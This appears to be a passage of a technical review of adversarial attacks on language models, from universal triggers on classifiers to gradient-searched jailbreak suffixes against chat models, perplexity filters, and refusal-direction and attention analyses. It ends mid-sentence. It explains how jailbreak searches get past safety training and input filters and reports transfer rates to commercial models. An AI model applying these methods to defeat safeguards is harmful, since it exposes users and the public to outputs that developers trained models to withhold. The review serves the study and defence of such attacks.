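The abstract of the paper's January 2021 revision reports that SNLI entailment accuracy fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. These are the three models' average scores before the attack and with "championship" as the trigger. With "nobody", the average is 0.23%.

The abstract also reports that models answered 72% of "why" questions with the attacker's phrase. That figure corresponds to 72.9% (113 of 155 questions) on BiDAF with ELMo, after the researchers had removed some tokens from the trigger. They chose which tokens to remove by querying that model, which requires more access than trying a finished trigger on it. BiDAF, the source model, answered with the phrase only 31.6% of the time (49 of 155).

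### Transfer to other models

Wallace and colleagues reported that triggers transferred to other models on every task where they tested this. On SNLI, DA with ELMo lost an average of 90.25 percentage points of accuracy on entailment pairs, slightly more than the two models used to find the triggers. The 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model produced explicitly racist statements in 58 of 100 texts when given the trigger found on the 117-million-parameter model.

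Subtracting the effect of the answer phrase makes the reading comprehension results weaker. On "when" questions, the trigger succeeded 20.8% of the time on QANet, but "january 2014" alone succeeded 19.2%, so the other words added only 1.6 points. On BiDAF they added 15.4 points. QANet, the only one of the three target models with a different architecture, showed the smallest gain on "why", "when" and "where" questions.

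Building the triggers on two BiDAF models with different random starting points, instead of on one model, raised the success rate in seven of nine combinations of question type ("who", "when" or "where") and target model. For BiDAF with ELMo, the success rate on "where" questions rose from 5.9% to 30.7%. The new triggers did slightly worse on the original BiDAF model, which suggests that the first ones had partly exploited its peculiarities. Liu and colleagues had already found that using several source models helped in attacks on images.

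All these tests used few target models, and the targets had much in common with the source models. The SNLI models were trained on the same sentence pairs, the reading models were trained on the same questions, and the two GPT-2 models differed mainly in size. Shared training data would give the models the same surface cues, so these results do not show that a trigger would work on a model trained on different data.

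Song and colleagues tested this more directly with sentiment triggers. The table gives the fall in the target model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source | Target | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| LSTM trained on SST | LSTM trained on IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| LSTM trained on IMDB | LSTM trained on SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

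SST and IMDB are separate sets of film reviews that cover the same task. The triggers therefore still worked when the architecture or the dataset changed, but their strength varied widely. Nobody in these studies tried a trigger on a model that differed in architecture, dataset and task at once.

### How far dataset bias explains the triggers

If models have learned surface cues, a search for triggers should find those cues. To test this, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI hypotheses by how strongly they were associated with each label, using the same PMI measure as Gururangan and colleagues. All ten triggers listed for contradiction, including "nobody", and eight of the ten for neutral were in the top 5% of words for their label.

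The researchers also ran the test in reverse, taking words with high PMI for contradiction from the ranking and putting them in front of entailment hypotheses. Accuracy on these pairs fell to 2.26% with "no" and 3.77% with "naked". Together with the earlier result for "tv", this is good evidence that the SNLI triggers exploit patterns in the data.

An attacker can find universal triggers without the original data. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) first used the gradient to build texts that a model assigned to a label with high confidence. For positive reviews, these texts contained words such as "energizes" and "captivating". The researchers then searched for triggers on 300 to 400 of these artificial texts instead of real examples. A trigger found this way lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as a trigger found with real reviews. Both triggers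 contained the word "useless", although the researchers had tried to exclude sentiment words, so part of the drop may be a reasonable response to a negative word. This problem does not affect their result on SNLI, where one word lowered entailment accuracy from 90.95% to less than 0.6%.

#### Why contradictions resisted

Single words lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by only about 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models predicted entailment mainly when the two sentences shared many words, the same tendency that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. A fixed word cannot increase the overlap, because it does not depend on the premise. If five of a hypothesis's six words occur in the premise, adding "joyously" lowers the overlap to five of seven.

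The new answers fit this explanation. "Joyously" raised the share of contradiction pairs that DA labeled neutral from 10.10% to 29.04% but lowered the share it labeled entailment from 5.10% to 0.03%. Only five of the ten triggers listed for entailment were in the top 5% by PMI, and even strongly associated words such as "near" and "device" had little effect. The researchers did not vary the overlap, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

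Longer triggers overcame some of the resistance. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a five-word trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search, "mammals tall beings interact near", lowered ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.83% to 13.44%. The trigger contains the kind of general words that crowd workers had often used for entailment. But Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so the model may have switched to "neutral" rather than "entailment".

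#### What the reading models looked for

Word counts explained less on SQuAD, as the earlier comparison with strongly associated words showed. Wallace and colleagues found that the type of question explained more. They cut each question down to its first word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and applied the triggers again. BiDAF now chose the attacker's answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why". With no other question words to match, the model selected the phrase that looked most like an answer of the right type. The other words in a full question therefore partly protect the model against the triggers.

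Word order also mattered, but more for some triggers than for others. Shuffling the words around the answer lowered the average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7% for "why" questions, but only from 42.9% to 34.8% for "where" questions. Moving the trigger from the beginning to the end of the paragraph raised the success rate for "why" questions to 37.4% and lowered it for the other three types. Word associations alone cannot explain these differences, so the models must also have learned something about order and position.

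Dataset bias leaves other triggers unexplained. The researchers did not compare the sentiment triggers with word counts, and the words "zoning tapping fiennes" do not suggest a bad film. They described the GPT-2 trigger as nonsensical. Such strings might exploit rare associations in the training data or a quirk of one model's embeddings, but these experiments cannot show which. This affects whether a trigger transfers, because another model trained on the same data would probably share the association but not the quirk.

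### Triggers that change the right answer

Adding the trigger "nobody" can change the meaning of a text, so the correct label may change along with the model's answer. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) examines this problem in a fact-checking model, a version of BERT called RoBERTa. The model reads a claim and a piece of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

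Their first search, based on the same method, often returned words such as "nothing" and "nobody". On supported claims, the ten best triggers for the answer "refutes" lowered the model's F1 score from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. But putting "nothing" in front of a true claim can make it false, which makes "refutes" the right answer. The researchers concluded that such reversals explained part of the apparent success.

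They therefore changed the search to look for words that both misled the fact-checker and kept the claim similar to the original, as scored by another model. With this second goal, the average F1 score for the same attack was 0.702, so the triggers had lost most of their effect. A few still worked well, but the best of them was "never", which also reverses a claim's meaning, so the similarity score had not removed the problem.

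The same objection applies less clearly to "nobody" on SNLI, because "nobody a man is outdoors" is ungrammatical. "Tv" and "championship" are better evidence of a fault in the models, since neither word negates anything.

Atanasova and colleagues also used GPT-2 to write complete claims around the triggers, such as "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize", where "already" is the trigger. Annotators rated the claims built with both goals 4.63 out of 5 for quality on average and assigned each its correct label. The fact-checker's F1 score was 0.635 on these 156 claims, compared with 0.866 on the original ones. Each claim is a new text, so the claims are not universal in the way a single fixed string is. Some may also be harder to check for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

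### Natural-sounding triggers

A reader would notice the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" at once, and a program could detect it because its words are rare. Song and colleagues report that these words occur an average of 14 times in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews, so they searched for triggers that sound like English.

Their method avoids the problem of discrete tokens by searching somewhere else. A text generator, trained on a large collection of sentences, turns a vector of random numbers $n$ into a short phrase. The vector is continuous, so the attacker can change it in small steps to raise the classifier's loss:

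$$n_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(n_0)}\left[n_t + \eta \nabla_{n_t} \mathcal{L}(F(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $x'$ is the text with the phrase in front, $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the vector within a distance $\epsilon$ of its starting point $n_0$, because the generator tends to produce bad English from vectors far from it. This is the projected gradient descent used on images, except that the limit applies to the generator's input instead of the text. The program runs the search from 256 starting points and picks a phrase that gives the classifier low accuracy and has a high probability under GPT-2.

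One of the new triggers, "combined energy efficiency", lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%, while a nonsense trigger of the same length lowered it to 9.10%. People who compared the two kinds found the new triggers more natural 77.78% of the time. When shown texts one at a time, they rated only 44.27% of the new triggers as natural, compared with 83.11% of ordinary texts. The researchers found almost no correlation between naturalness and success among the 256 candidates for one attack, so a more natural trigger need not be less effective.

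But a trigger phrase that makes sense is also more likely to change the correct label. On SNLI, "he was jailed" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%. If the premise doesn't say that anyone was jailed, it no longer entails a hypothesis that begins with this phrase. The raters judged only whether the text sounded natural, so the study does not show how many of its SNLI examples still had the correct label. The sentiment results are more convincing because the search excluded sentiment words.

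Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept Wallace and colleagues' search but limited triggers to common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and used GPT-2 to penalize improbable phrases. They report that triggers lowered the classifier's accuracy to as little as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. They did not exclude sentiment words, and one trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that begins this way is at least partly negative, so a classifier that changes its answer may not be making a mistake. Even "bad bad bad", which they chose by hand, lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%.

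They also trained a classifier repeatedly on new triggers. Its accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 82.5% to 83.9%. Since the triggers expressed sentiment, the classifier may partly have learned to discount praise at the start of a review. The experiments used a small sentiment classifier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

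In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for short, irrelevant sentences that would make newer reasoning models solve math problems incorrectly. They had one language model propose changes to a problem and a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, try to solve it, without using gradients. V3 gave wrong answers on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved. When the researchers gave those altered problems to a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, it got 114 of them wrong, or about 20%. A manual check found that only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning and that about 80% of those showed a real error, so about half of the apparent successes were valid.

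The researchers then picked three sentences that did not depend on the problem and added each to 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without them, and 4.5% when the researchers counted a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. This comparison overstates the attack's effect, because if R1 made independent errors 1.5% of the time, three attempts at each problem would produce at least one error in about 4.4% of cases. Individually, one sentence doubled the error rate, another raised it by a factor of 1.7, and the third had no effect. Even the doubling is weak evidence, because an error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only three or four wrong answers.

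## From classifiers to chat models, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, the goal of many text attacks changed from making a classifier give a wrong label to making a chat model produce a reply its developers had trained it not to give. The search methods changed less. Researchers had designed some of them to study models or write useful prompts, and other researchers later reused these for attacks. All the models in this section date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates don't describe current models.

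### A different kind of target

Safety training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests, using examples of good replies and people's ratings of the model's replies. According to Millière, it makes a few acceptable answers to such requests far more probable than all others, but there is evidence that it does not erase what the model learned earlier.

Unlike someone attacking a classifier, someone attacking a chat model doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. Adding "nobody" to a sentence can change its correct label, but no added words make a harmful reply the right one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, suggest that this difference partly explains why strong attacks on language models came late. A classifier's mistake on nonsense text proves little, so earlier researchers had concentrated on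 keeping the altered text close to the original.

Judging whether an attack had succeeded became harder because, as with the GPT-2 triggers, the attacker has no single output to aim for, and someone has to decide which replies count as successes. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen offensive word. Under this rule, an attack counted as a success even when the chat model Vicuna swore and then said it was only joking.

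The chat format also restricts the attacker. The application puts its own markers around the user's message, so the attacker can't control the last tokens before the reply.

### AutoPrompt: the trigger search as a research tool

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the search for universal triggers to find out what a model already knew. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned to fill in blanks in text. To test such a model on film reviews, the researchers put a few trigger tokens and a blank after each review and looked at which words the model considered probable in the blank. The probability of a label $y$ is the sum over a set of words $\mathcal{V}_y$ that stand for it:

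$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x)$$

If "marvelous" and "extraordinary" are the only words for "positive" and have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, that label scores 0.05. The search then looks for trigger tokens that raise the correct label's score across many reviews. As in Wallace and colleagues' method, a first-order estimate picks the candidates and a forward pass checks each one.

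One of the resulting prompts for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model labeled 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. Versions of the models trained specifically for the task still did better, at 93.5% for BERT and 96.7% for RoBERTa.

The same method improved BERT's recall of facts. BERT's first answer was correct 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% with the best earlier single prompt. The trigger could not include proper nouns or answers that appeared in the training data, because the search could otherwise have put common answers into the prompt.

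The same search that finds strings for use in attacks can also find meaningless strings that make a model more accurate, so a string's effect isn't necessarily an error just because the string looks like nonsense. The surface cues also reappeared in the words that the method chose to stand for "contradiction" between sentence pairs, which included "Nobody" and "nor".

Shin and colleagues acknowledged that AutoPrompt was sometimes brittle. It changes one token at a time and keeps the best result, so it can stop at a string that no single change improves, even though a better one exists.

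### Searching between the tokens

Other researchers searched a continuous space, as attacks on images do. They adjusted vectors by gradient descent and converted them into tokens afterwards.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, called their method GBDA. Instead of one text, it looks for a probability distribution over tokens at each position. The model receives a mixture of embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

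$$\mathbf{e}(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j \, \mathbf{e}(j)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}(j)$ is the embedding of token $j$, $\pi_j$ is its probability and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Small changes to the probabilities produce small changes in the mixture, so the attacker can compute a useful gradient.

Real text has one token at each position rather than a mixture, so GBDA adds random noise to each token's score and divides the result by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax function. A low temperature makes each mixture close to a single token. If two tokens' scores differ by 1 after the noise is added, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined weight at $T = 1$ and 99.995% at $T = 0.1$.

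The method lowered BERT's accuracy in classifying news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%, and in classifying long film reviews from 93.0% to 3.0%. Guo and colleagues noted that some texts drawn from the distribution could fail even when the search had minimized the loss, so they drew several and tested each.

#### Why rounding can lose the effect

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a small model completes the sentence "The sky is", and someone wants to find one word that makes "blue" more probable when placed in front of it. Embeddings have two coordinates, the vocabulary offers three words, and the loss for an embedding $(a, b)$ is

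$$J = 0.1 + 10\,(a - 0.4)^2 + 0.5\,(b - 0.4)^2$$

| Input | Embedding | Distance from the best vector | Loss | Probability of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best vector | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0.10 | 90% |
| "tea" | (0.0, 0.4) | 0.40 | 1.70 | 18% |
| "cup" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.45 | 1.72 | 18% |
| "lamp" | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.80 | 0.42 | 66% |

Gradient descent from "cup" reaches the best vector, which isn't the embedding of any word. The nearest word is "tea", and rounding to it brings the probability back to 18%, where the search began. "Lamp" is twice as far away but would be much better, because the loss rises slowly in that direction. Distance between embeddings therefore doesn't reliably predict a word's effect.

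Mixtures have a similar problem. A mixture of 60% "tea" and 40% "cup" has the embedding (0.32, 0.48) and gives "blue" a probability of 85%, while either word alone gives it 18%.

#### PEZ: keeping the vector and testing the token

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, tried to reduce this loss with a method called PEZ. They wanted to write prompts for image generators and classifiers automatically. Their method keeps a continuous vector $P$ but computes the gradient at the nearest real token, $P'$:

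$$P' = \text{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma \, \nabla_{P'} L(P')$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. If a method instead rounds the vector itself after every step, a step that is too short to reach another token has no effect, and the search can stay at the same token forever. PEZ adds up the short steps until a different token becomes the nearest.

In the toy case, the gradient at "cup" is (8, 0.2). With a step size of 0.02, each step lowers the vector's first coordinate by 0.16, and after three steps "tea" is nearest. The gradient at "tea" points the other way, so the search returns to "cup" and then alternates between the two without ever trying "lamp". Testing all three words with a forward pass would find "lamp" at once.

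A continuous prompt for GPT-2 Large reached 93.35% accuracy on film reviews. PEZ reached about 88% with real tokens, compared with 80.84% for the same template without an added prompt. Using real tokens therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, although a better search might reduce the gap. Unlike a continuous prompt, a prompt made of real tokens can be used on other models, even though their embedding spaces differ. A prompt from a version of PEZ that also favored fluent text raised the accuracy of a larger model, OPT-6.7B, from 58.72% to 72.39%.

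### Failed attacks and what they showed

Carlini and colleagues tested GBDA and a newer token search called ARCA on chat models. ARCA resembles AutoPrompt but computes its estimates at several possible tokens instead of only the current one. The table shows the success rates when the attacker could add up to 30 tokens after a question.

| Model | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with no chat or safety training | 84% | 16% |
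| LLaMA, with no explicit safety training | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna, with safety training | 8% | 1% |

Safety training might have made Vicuna robust, or the searches might have been too weak to find strings that worked. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers built harmless test cases that they knew had a solution.

After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always predicts "Obama", but a few unusual contexts make another token more probable. If an opening bracket comes before the name, the model closes the bracket instead. The researchers tried up to a million short contexts for each of many such phrases and recorded the rarest outputs. They then tested whether each attack could find any context that produced the same output. Only about one context in a million worked, so the test cases were hard, but each had at least one solution.

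Brute force solved every case by construction. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. When the researchers allowed ten times as many tokens, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. They tested only GPT-2 because brute force requires so much computation, but argued that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" concluded that the failed attacks on Vicuna were not evidence of robustness. Better attacks had already broken image classifiers that also seemed robust.

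Attacks on chat models that accept images gave a clearer result. These models turn an image into vectors and process them much like token embeddings, so the researchers could apply projected gradient descent to the pixels. The attack produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four models tested.

Carlini and colleagues therefore conjectured that a better search could also break text-only models. Their evidence from images shows that harmful input vectors exist, but as in the toy case, there may be no token close enough to have the same effect. The harmless test cases support the conjecture better, since they show directly that the searches missed strings that existed.

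### Zou and colleagues' search

Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture the same year with a modified version of AutoPrompt that searches for an adversarial suffix. Their method differs from the earlier trigger search in two main ways.

The first difference is the loss. Since a harmful reply can take many forms, the method measures only how probable a chosen opening is. For a request $r$, a suffix $s$ and an opening of $H$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$, the loss is

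$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This can be enough because the opening becomes part of the model's input and makes a matching continuation more likely. A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful reply, because the text after the opening can still be harmless. Someone therefore has to judge the whole reply.

The methods also differ in how they choose swaps. AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and compares replacements only there, while Zou and colleagues' method compares replacements across all positions and makes the best one. If the best swaps at three positions would lower the loss by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6, their method can make the third swap, while AutoPrompt lowers the loss by only 0.1 if it has picked the first position.

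They compared the methods on 100 harmful strings that Vicuna had to reproduce exactly. Their search succeeded on 88% of the strings, AutoPrompt on 25%, and PEZ and GBDA on none. The failure of PEZ and GBDA is consistent with the toy case, but the comparison doesn't show which step of those methods failed.

How much the new search improves on AutoPrompt depends on the test. When any real attempt by the model to carry out a harmful request counted as success, AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna and the new search on 99%. Getting the model to reproduce a given text exactly is much harder, so that test separates the two methods more clearly.

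#### The published transfer rates

The researchers built suffixes on Vicuna and similar open models, then tried them on commercial ones. The introduction to the paper gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2, a Google model, and 2.1% for Claude. The detailed results are somewhat different:

| Target model | Without a suffix | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
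| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The 84% figure therefore describes GPT-3.5 much better than GPT-4, and the 2.1% applies only to Claude 2. The last column also overstates how well any one string transferred, because a request counts as a success if at least one of several suffixes worked. No single suffix succeeded on more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4 or 36.1% of requests to PaLM-2. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight replies to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. Meade and colleagues later disputed that such strings transfer reliably.

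Zou and colleagues suggested that the rate was high for GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was partly a copy of it. Vicuna's developers had trained their model on replies from ChatGPT. In research on images, attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between independent models. The explanation also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, since a copy would probably learn many of the same brittle patterns.

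The guess is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks built on those would transfer better. The guess also doesn't explain the results for PaLM-2 and Claude 1, unless training on similar internet text is enough for attacks to transfer. Claude 2's low rate may have another cause, because its chat interface seemed to block some requests before they reached the model.

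### Flagging improbable strings

Most of these suffixes look like nonsense, and a language model can measure this. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

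The filter blocks a prompt if this average exceeds a threshold. Suppose each token of an ordinary request has a probability of 0.1, which contributes 2.3 to the average, and each token of a nonsense string has a probability of 0.0001, which contributes 9.2. A prompt with ten tokens of each has an average of 5.8, so a filter with a threshold of 4 blocks it.

If the request has 90 tokens and the string still has ten, the average is only 3.0 and the prompt passes. The researchers therefore also tested a version that checks short stretches of text separately, which would find the ten improbable tokens however long the request was.

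On five chat models, the simple filter let through at most 1% of prompts with a suffix from Zou and colleagues' search, and the version that checked short stretches of text let through none. A string that worked on a model alone could therefore still fail when a filter screened the prompts.

The filter measures how unusual the wording is, not whether the request is harmful. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests, so every plainly worded request in the collection passed. The filter would also miss a manipulative prompt written in fluent English. In both cases, only the model's training or another safeguard could prevent a harmful reply.

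The filter also blocks harmless text. On average, its two versions rejected between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, and the stricter one rejected nearly 15% when it used Vicuna's probabilities. The researchers considered this too many to reject outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for strings that are both effective and probable. When the researchers gave more weight to probability, the attack soon worked no better than a plain request. Some strings still passed at lower weights, so the filter made attacks harder but did not stop all of them.

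This conflict between the two goals may come from the search method rather than the models. Song and colleagues had found almost no correlation between how natural a trigger sounded and how well it worked on a sentiment classifier. Jain and colleagues limited their conclusion to the search methods available in 2023.

### Does the weakness come from in-context learning?

A filter leaves the model itself unchanged, and Millière argues that the model's weakness comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. For example, a model shown a few English sentences with their French translations will usually translate another English sentence, although nobody trained it on that prompt. This ability makes language models useful for many tasks.

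His argument starts from experiments suggesting that in-context learning resembles training. In small transformers, a single forward pass can have much the same effect as steps of gradient descent on examples in the prompt. Actual training on as few as 100 harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. If a prompt acts like temporary training, it should be able to undo safety training for one conversation.

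Millière adds that developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and an attacker can exploit conflicts between the two goals. He concludes that a model can't become fully robust without losing much of its ability to follow new instructions. Longer prompts should make the problem worse because they leave more room for such temporary training.

Millière acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from toy models and may not apply to large ones. The argument is strongest for prompts that contain examples, because the model can learn from them, but a meaningless suffix contains none. He hypothesizes that certain tokens might select an internal goal that the model learned earlier.

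The history of adversarial examples also counts against the argument. Image classifiers and the small text classifiers of 2017 couldn't learn a task from a prompt, yet attackers fooled them easily. Models can therefore have this kind of weakness without in-context learning, although in-context learning may give attackers of chat models another method.

If a model's vulnerability depended largely on its ability to learn from a prompt, newer and more capable models should have been at least as easy to attack. Zou and colleagues instead found lower attack success rates for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and for Claude 2 than for Claude 1. However, the attack strings were developed on other models, so the lower rates may mean that the strings transferred poorly to the newer models, not that those models were robust. The results are also a poor test of the claim about long prompts, because the strings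 were short, even though Claude 2 could read up to 100,000 tokens, about three times as many as GPT-4.

When built directly on the target model, AutoPrompt's suffixes succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B but only 35% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model of the same size. Differences in training can therefore make a model much harder to attack with a given method. With Zou and colleagues' stronger search, the rates were 98% and 84%, so most of Llama-2's apparent advantage disappeared.

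These results fit Millière's more modest claim that the safety training of 2023 left models vulnerable. They don't test his claim that making a model more robust must make it less useful, because the researchers didn't measure how well each model learned from its prompts. Adversarial training did lower the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images. But that network didn't learn in context, so even if chat models show a similar trade-off, in-context learning need not be the cause.

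## Attacks on internal representations, and training against them, 2016 to 2026

Some researchers compared the activations of attacked and unattacked models to learn what an attack string does inside the model, which its success rate doesn't show. Others changed embeddings and activations directly, at first to train better text classifiers and later to test and train chat models. Most of these experiments used small models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates don't describe current models, but researchers still build on the methods in 2026.

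### Do triggers resemble the text they produce?

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), Subhash, Bialas and colleagues suggested that a trigger can look like nonsense to a reader while its internal vectors lie close to those of the text the attacker wants. They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 with the trigger Wallace and colleagues had built to produce racist text.

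They averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each text, which gave one vector of 768 numbers per text, and compared ten groups of texts. They then used UMAP, which maps vectors into fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbors together. The trigger and three variants lay closer to racist sentences than to sentences on other subjects, such as climate change. This held for several distance measures and from 3 to 250 dimensions.

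The result is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't test whether changing the vectors changed the output. The trigger also contains a word for a group of people, so it is unsurprising that it lies somewhat close to sentences about that group. Triggers for anti-vaccination and flat-Earth texts lay close to sentences on both sides of the argument, and GPT-2 sometimes continued them with text in favor of vaccination. The measure may therefore reflect a text's topic more than its viewpoint. Subhash and colleagues also warn that reducing the number of dimensions can give an incomplete picture.

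Researchers looked for signs that a sentiment classifier paid unusual attention to trigger tokens and found no conclusive evidence. Later experiments on chat models gave a clearer result.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations of chat models on harmful and harmless requests. They looked at the template tokens, the markers that the chat format puts between the user's request and the reply. For layer $\ell$ and template position $i$, they computed

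$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} h_i^{(\ell)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} h_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

Here $H$ is a set of 128 harmful requests, $B$ is a set of 128 harmless ones and $h_i^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the activation for request $t$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The formula gives one vector for each layer and position. The model's refusal direction is the vector that affected refusals most while changing other behavior little.

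Suppose activations have two coordinates and average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation points in the refusal direction. It is 0.78 for an activation of (2.5, 2) and 0.10 for (0.2, 2), so the first request looks much more like one the model would refuse.

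A difference between averages is again only a correlation, since a model could represent harmful subjects without that information affecting whether it refuses. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activations. When they removed the component along the refusal direction, 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, answered that yoga could be dangerous.

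Removing the direction did little damage to the models' general abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and math changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because some of its questions are close to subjects that chat models refuse to discuss.

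These experiments are good causal evidence that the direction affects refusal. They don't show what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues note that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Other directions affect refusal too. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that infinitely many directions, which together form cones, can control refusal.

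*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusing tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet adding any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction can therefore be enough to change how often a model refuses, even if the model represents refusal in a more complicated way.

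### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activation at the last position was strongly aligned with the refusal direction when there was no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

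The researchers then studied the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer that collect information from earlier positions. These heads normally attended to the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix. A plausible explanation is that the heads then pick up less of the harmful content, which weakens the refusal direction, so the model doesn't refuse. The researchers had intervened on the direction to show that it affects refusal, but they only observed the shift in attention.

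A 2023 study had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results may be compatible. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the request, from a refusal direction, measured at the template tokens. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

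### How suffixes capture attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used interventions to test the role of attention. They used Zou and colleagues' search to build 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, on Gemma2-2B, a small Google chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

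The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to different later parts of the text. The attacks consistently failed when the flow to the template tokens was blocked, but only occasionally when the flow to the reply itself was.

The suffix does more than make the model begin its reply with a word such as "Sure", even though the search measures only how probable that opening is. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by starting the reply with an agreeing phrase themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the attention to the template tokens still turned more than 60% of successful attacks into failures.

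They also ran the test in the other direction, using 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. The copied outputs also contain information from the request, but the request was the same in each pair, so the difference must come from the suffix.

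#### Measuring the suffix's share

The output of attention at the last template token is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. Let $y$ be this output and $y_S$ the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

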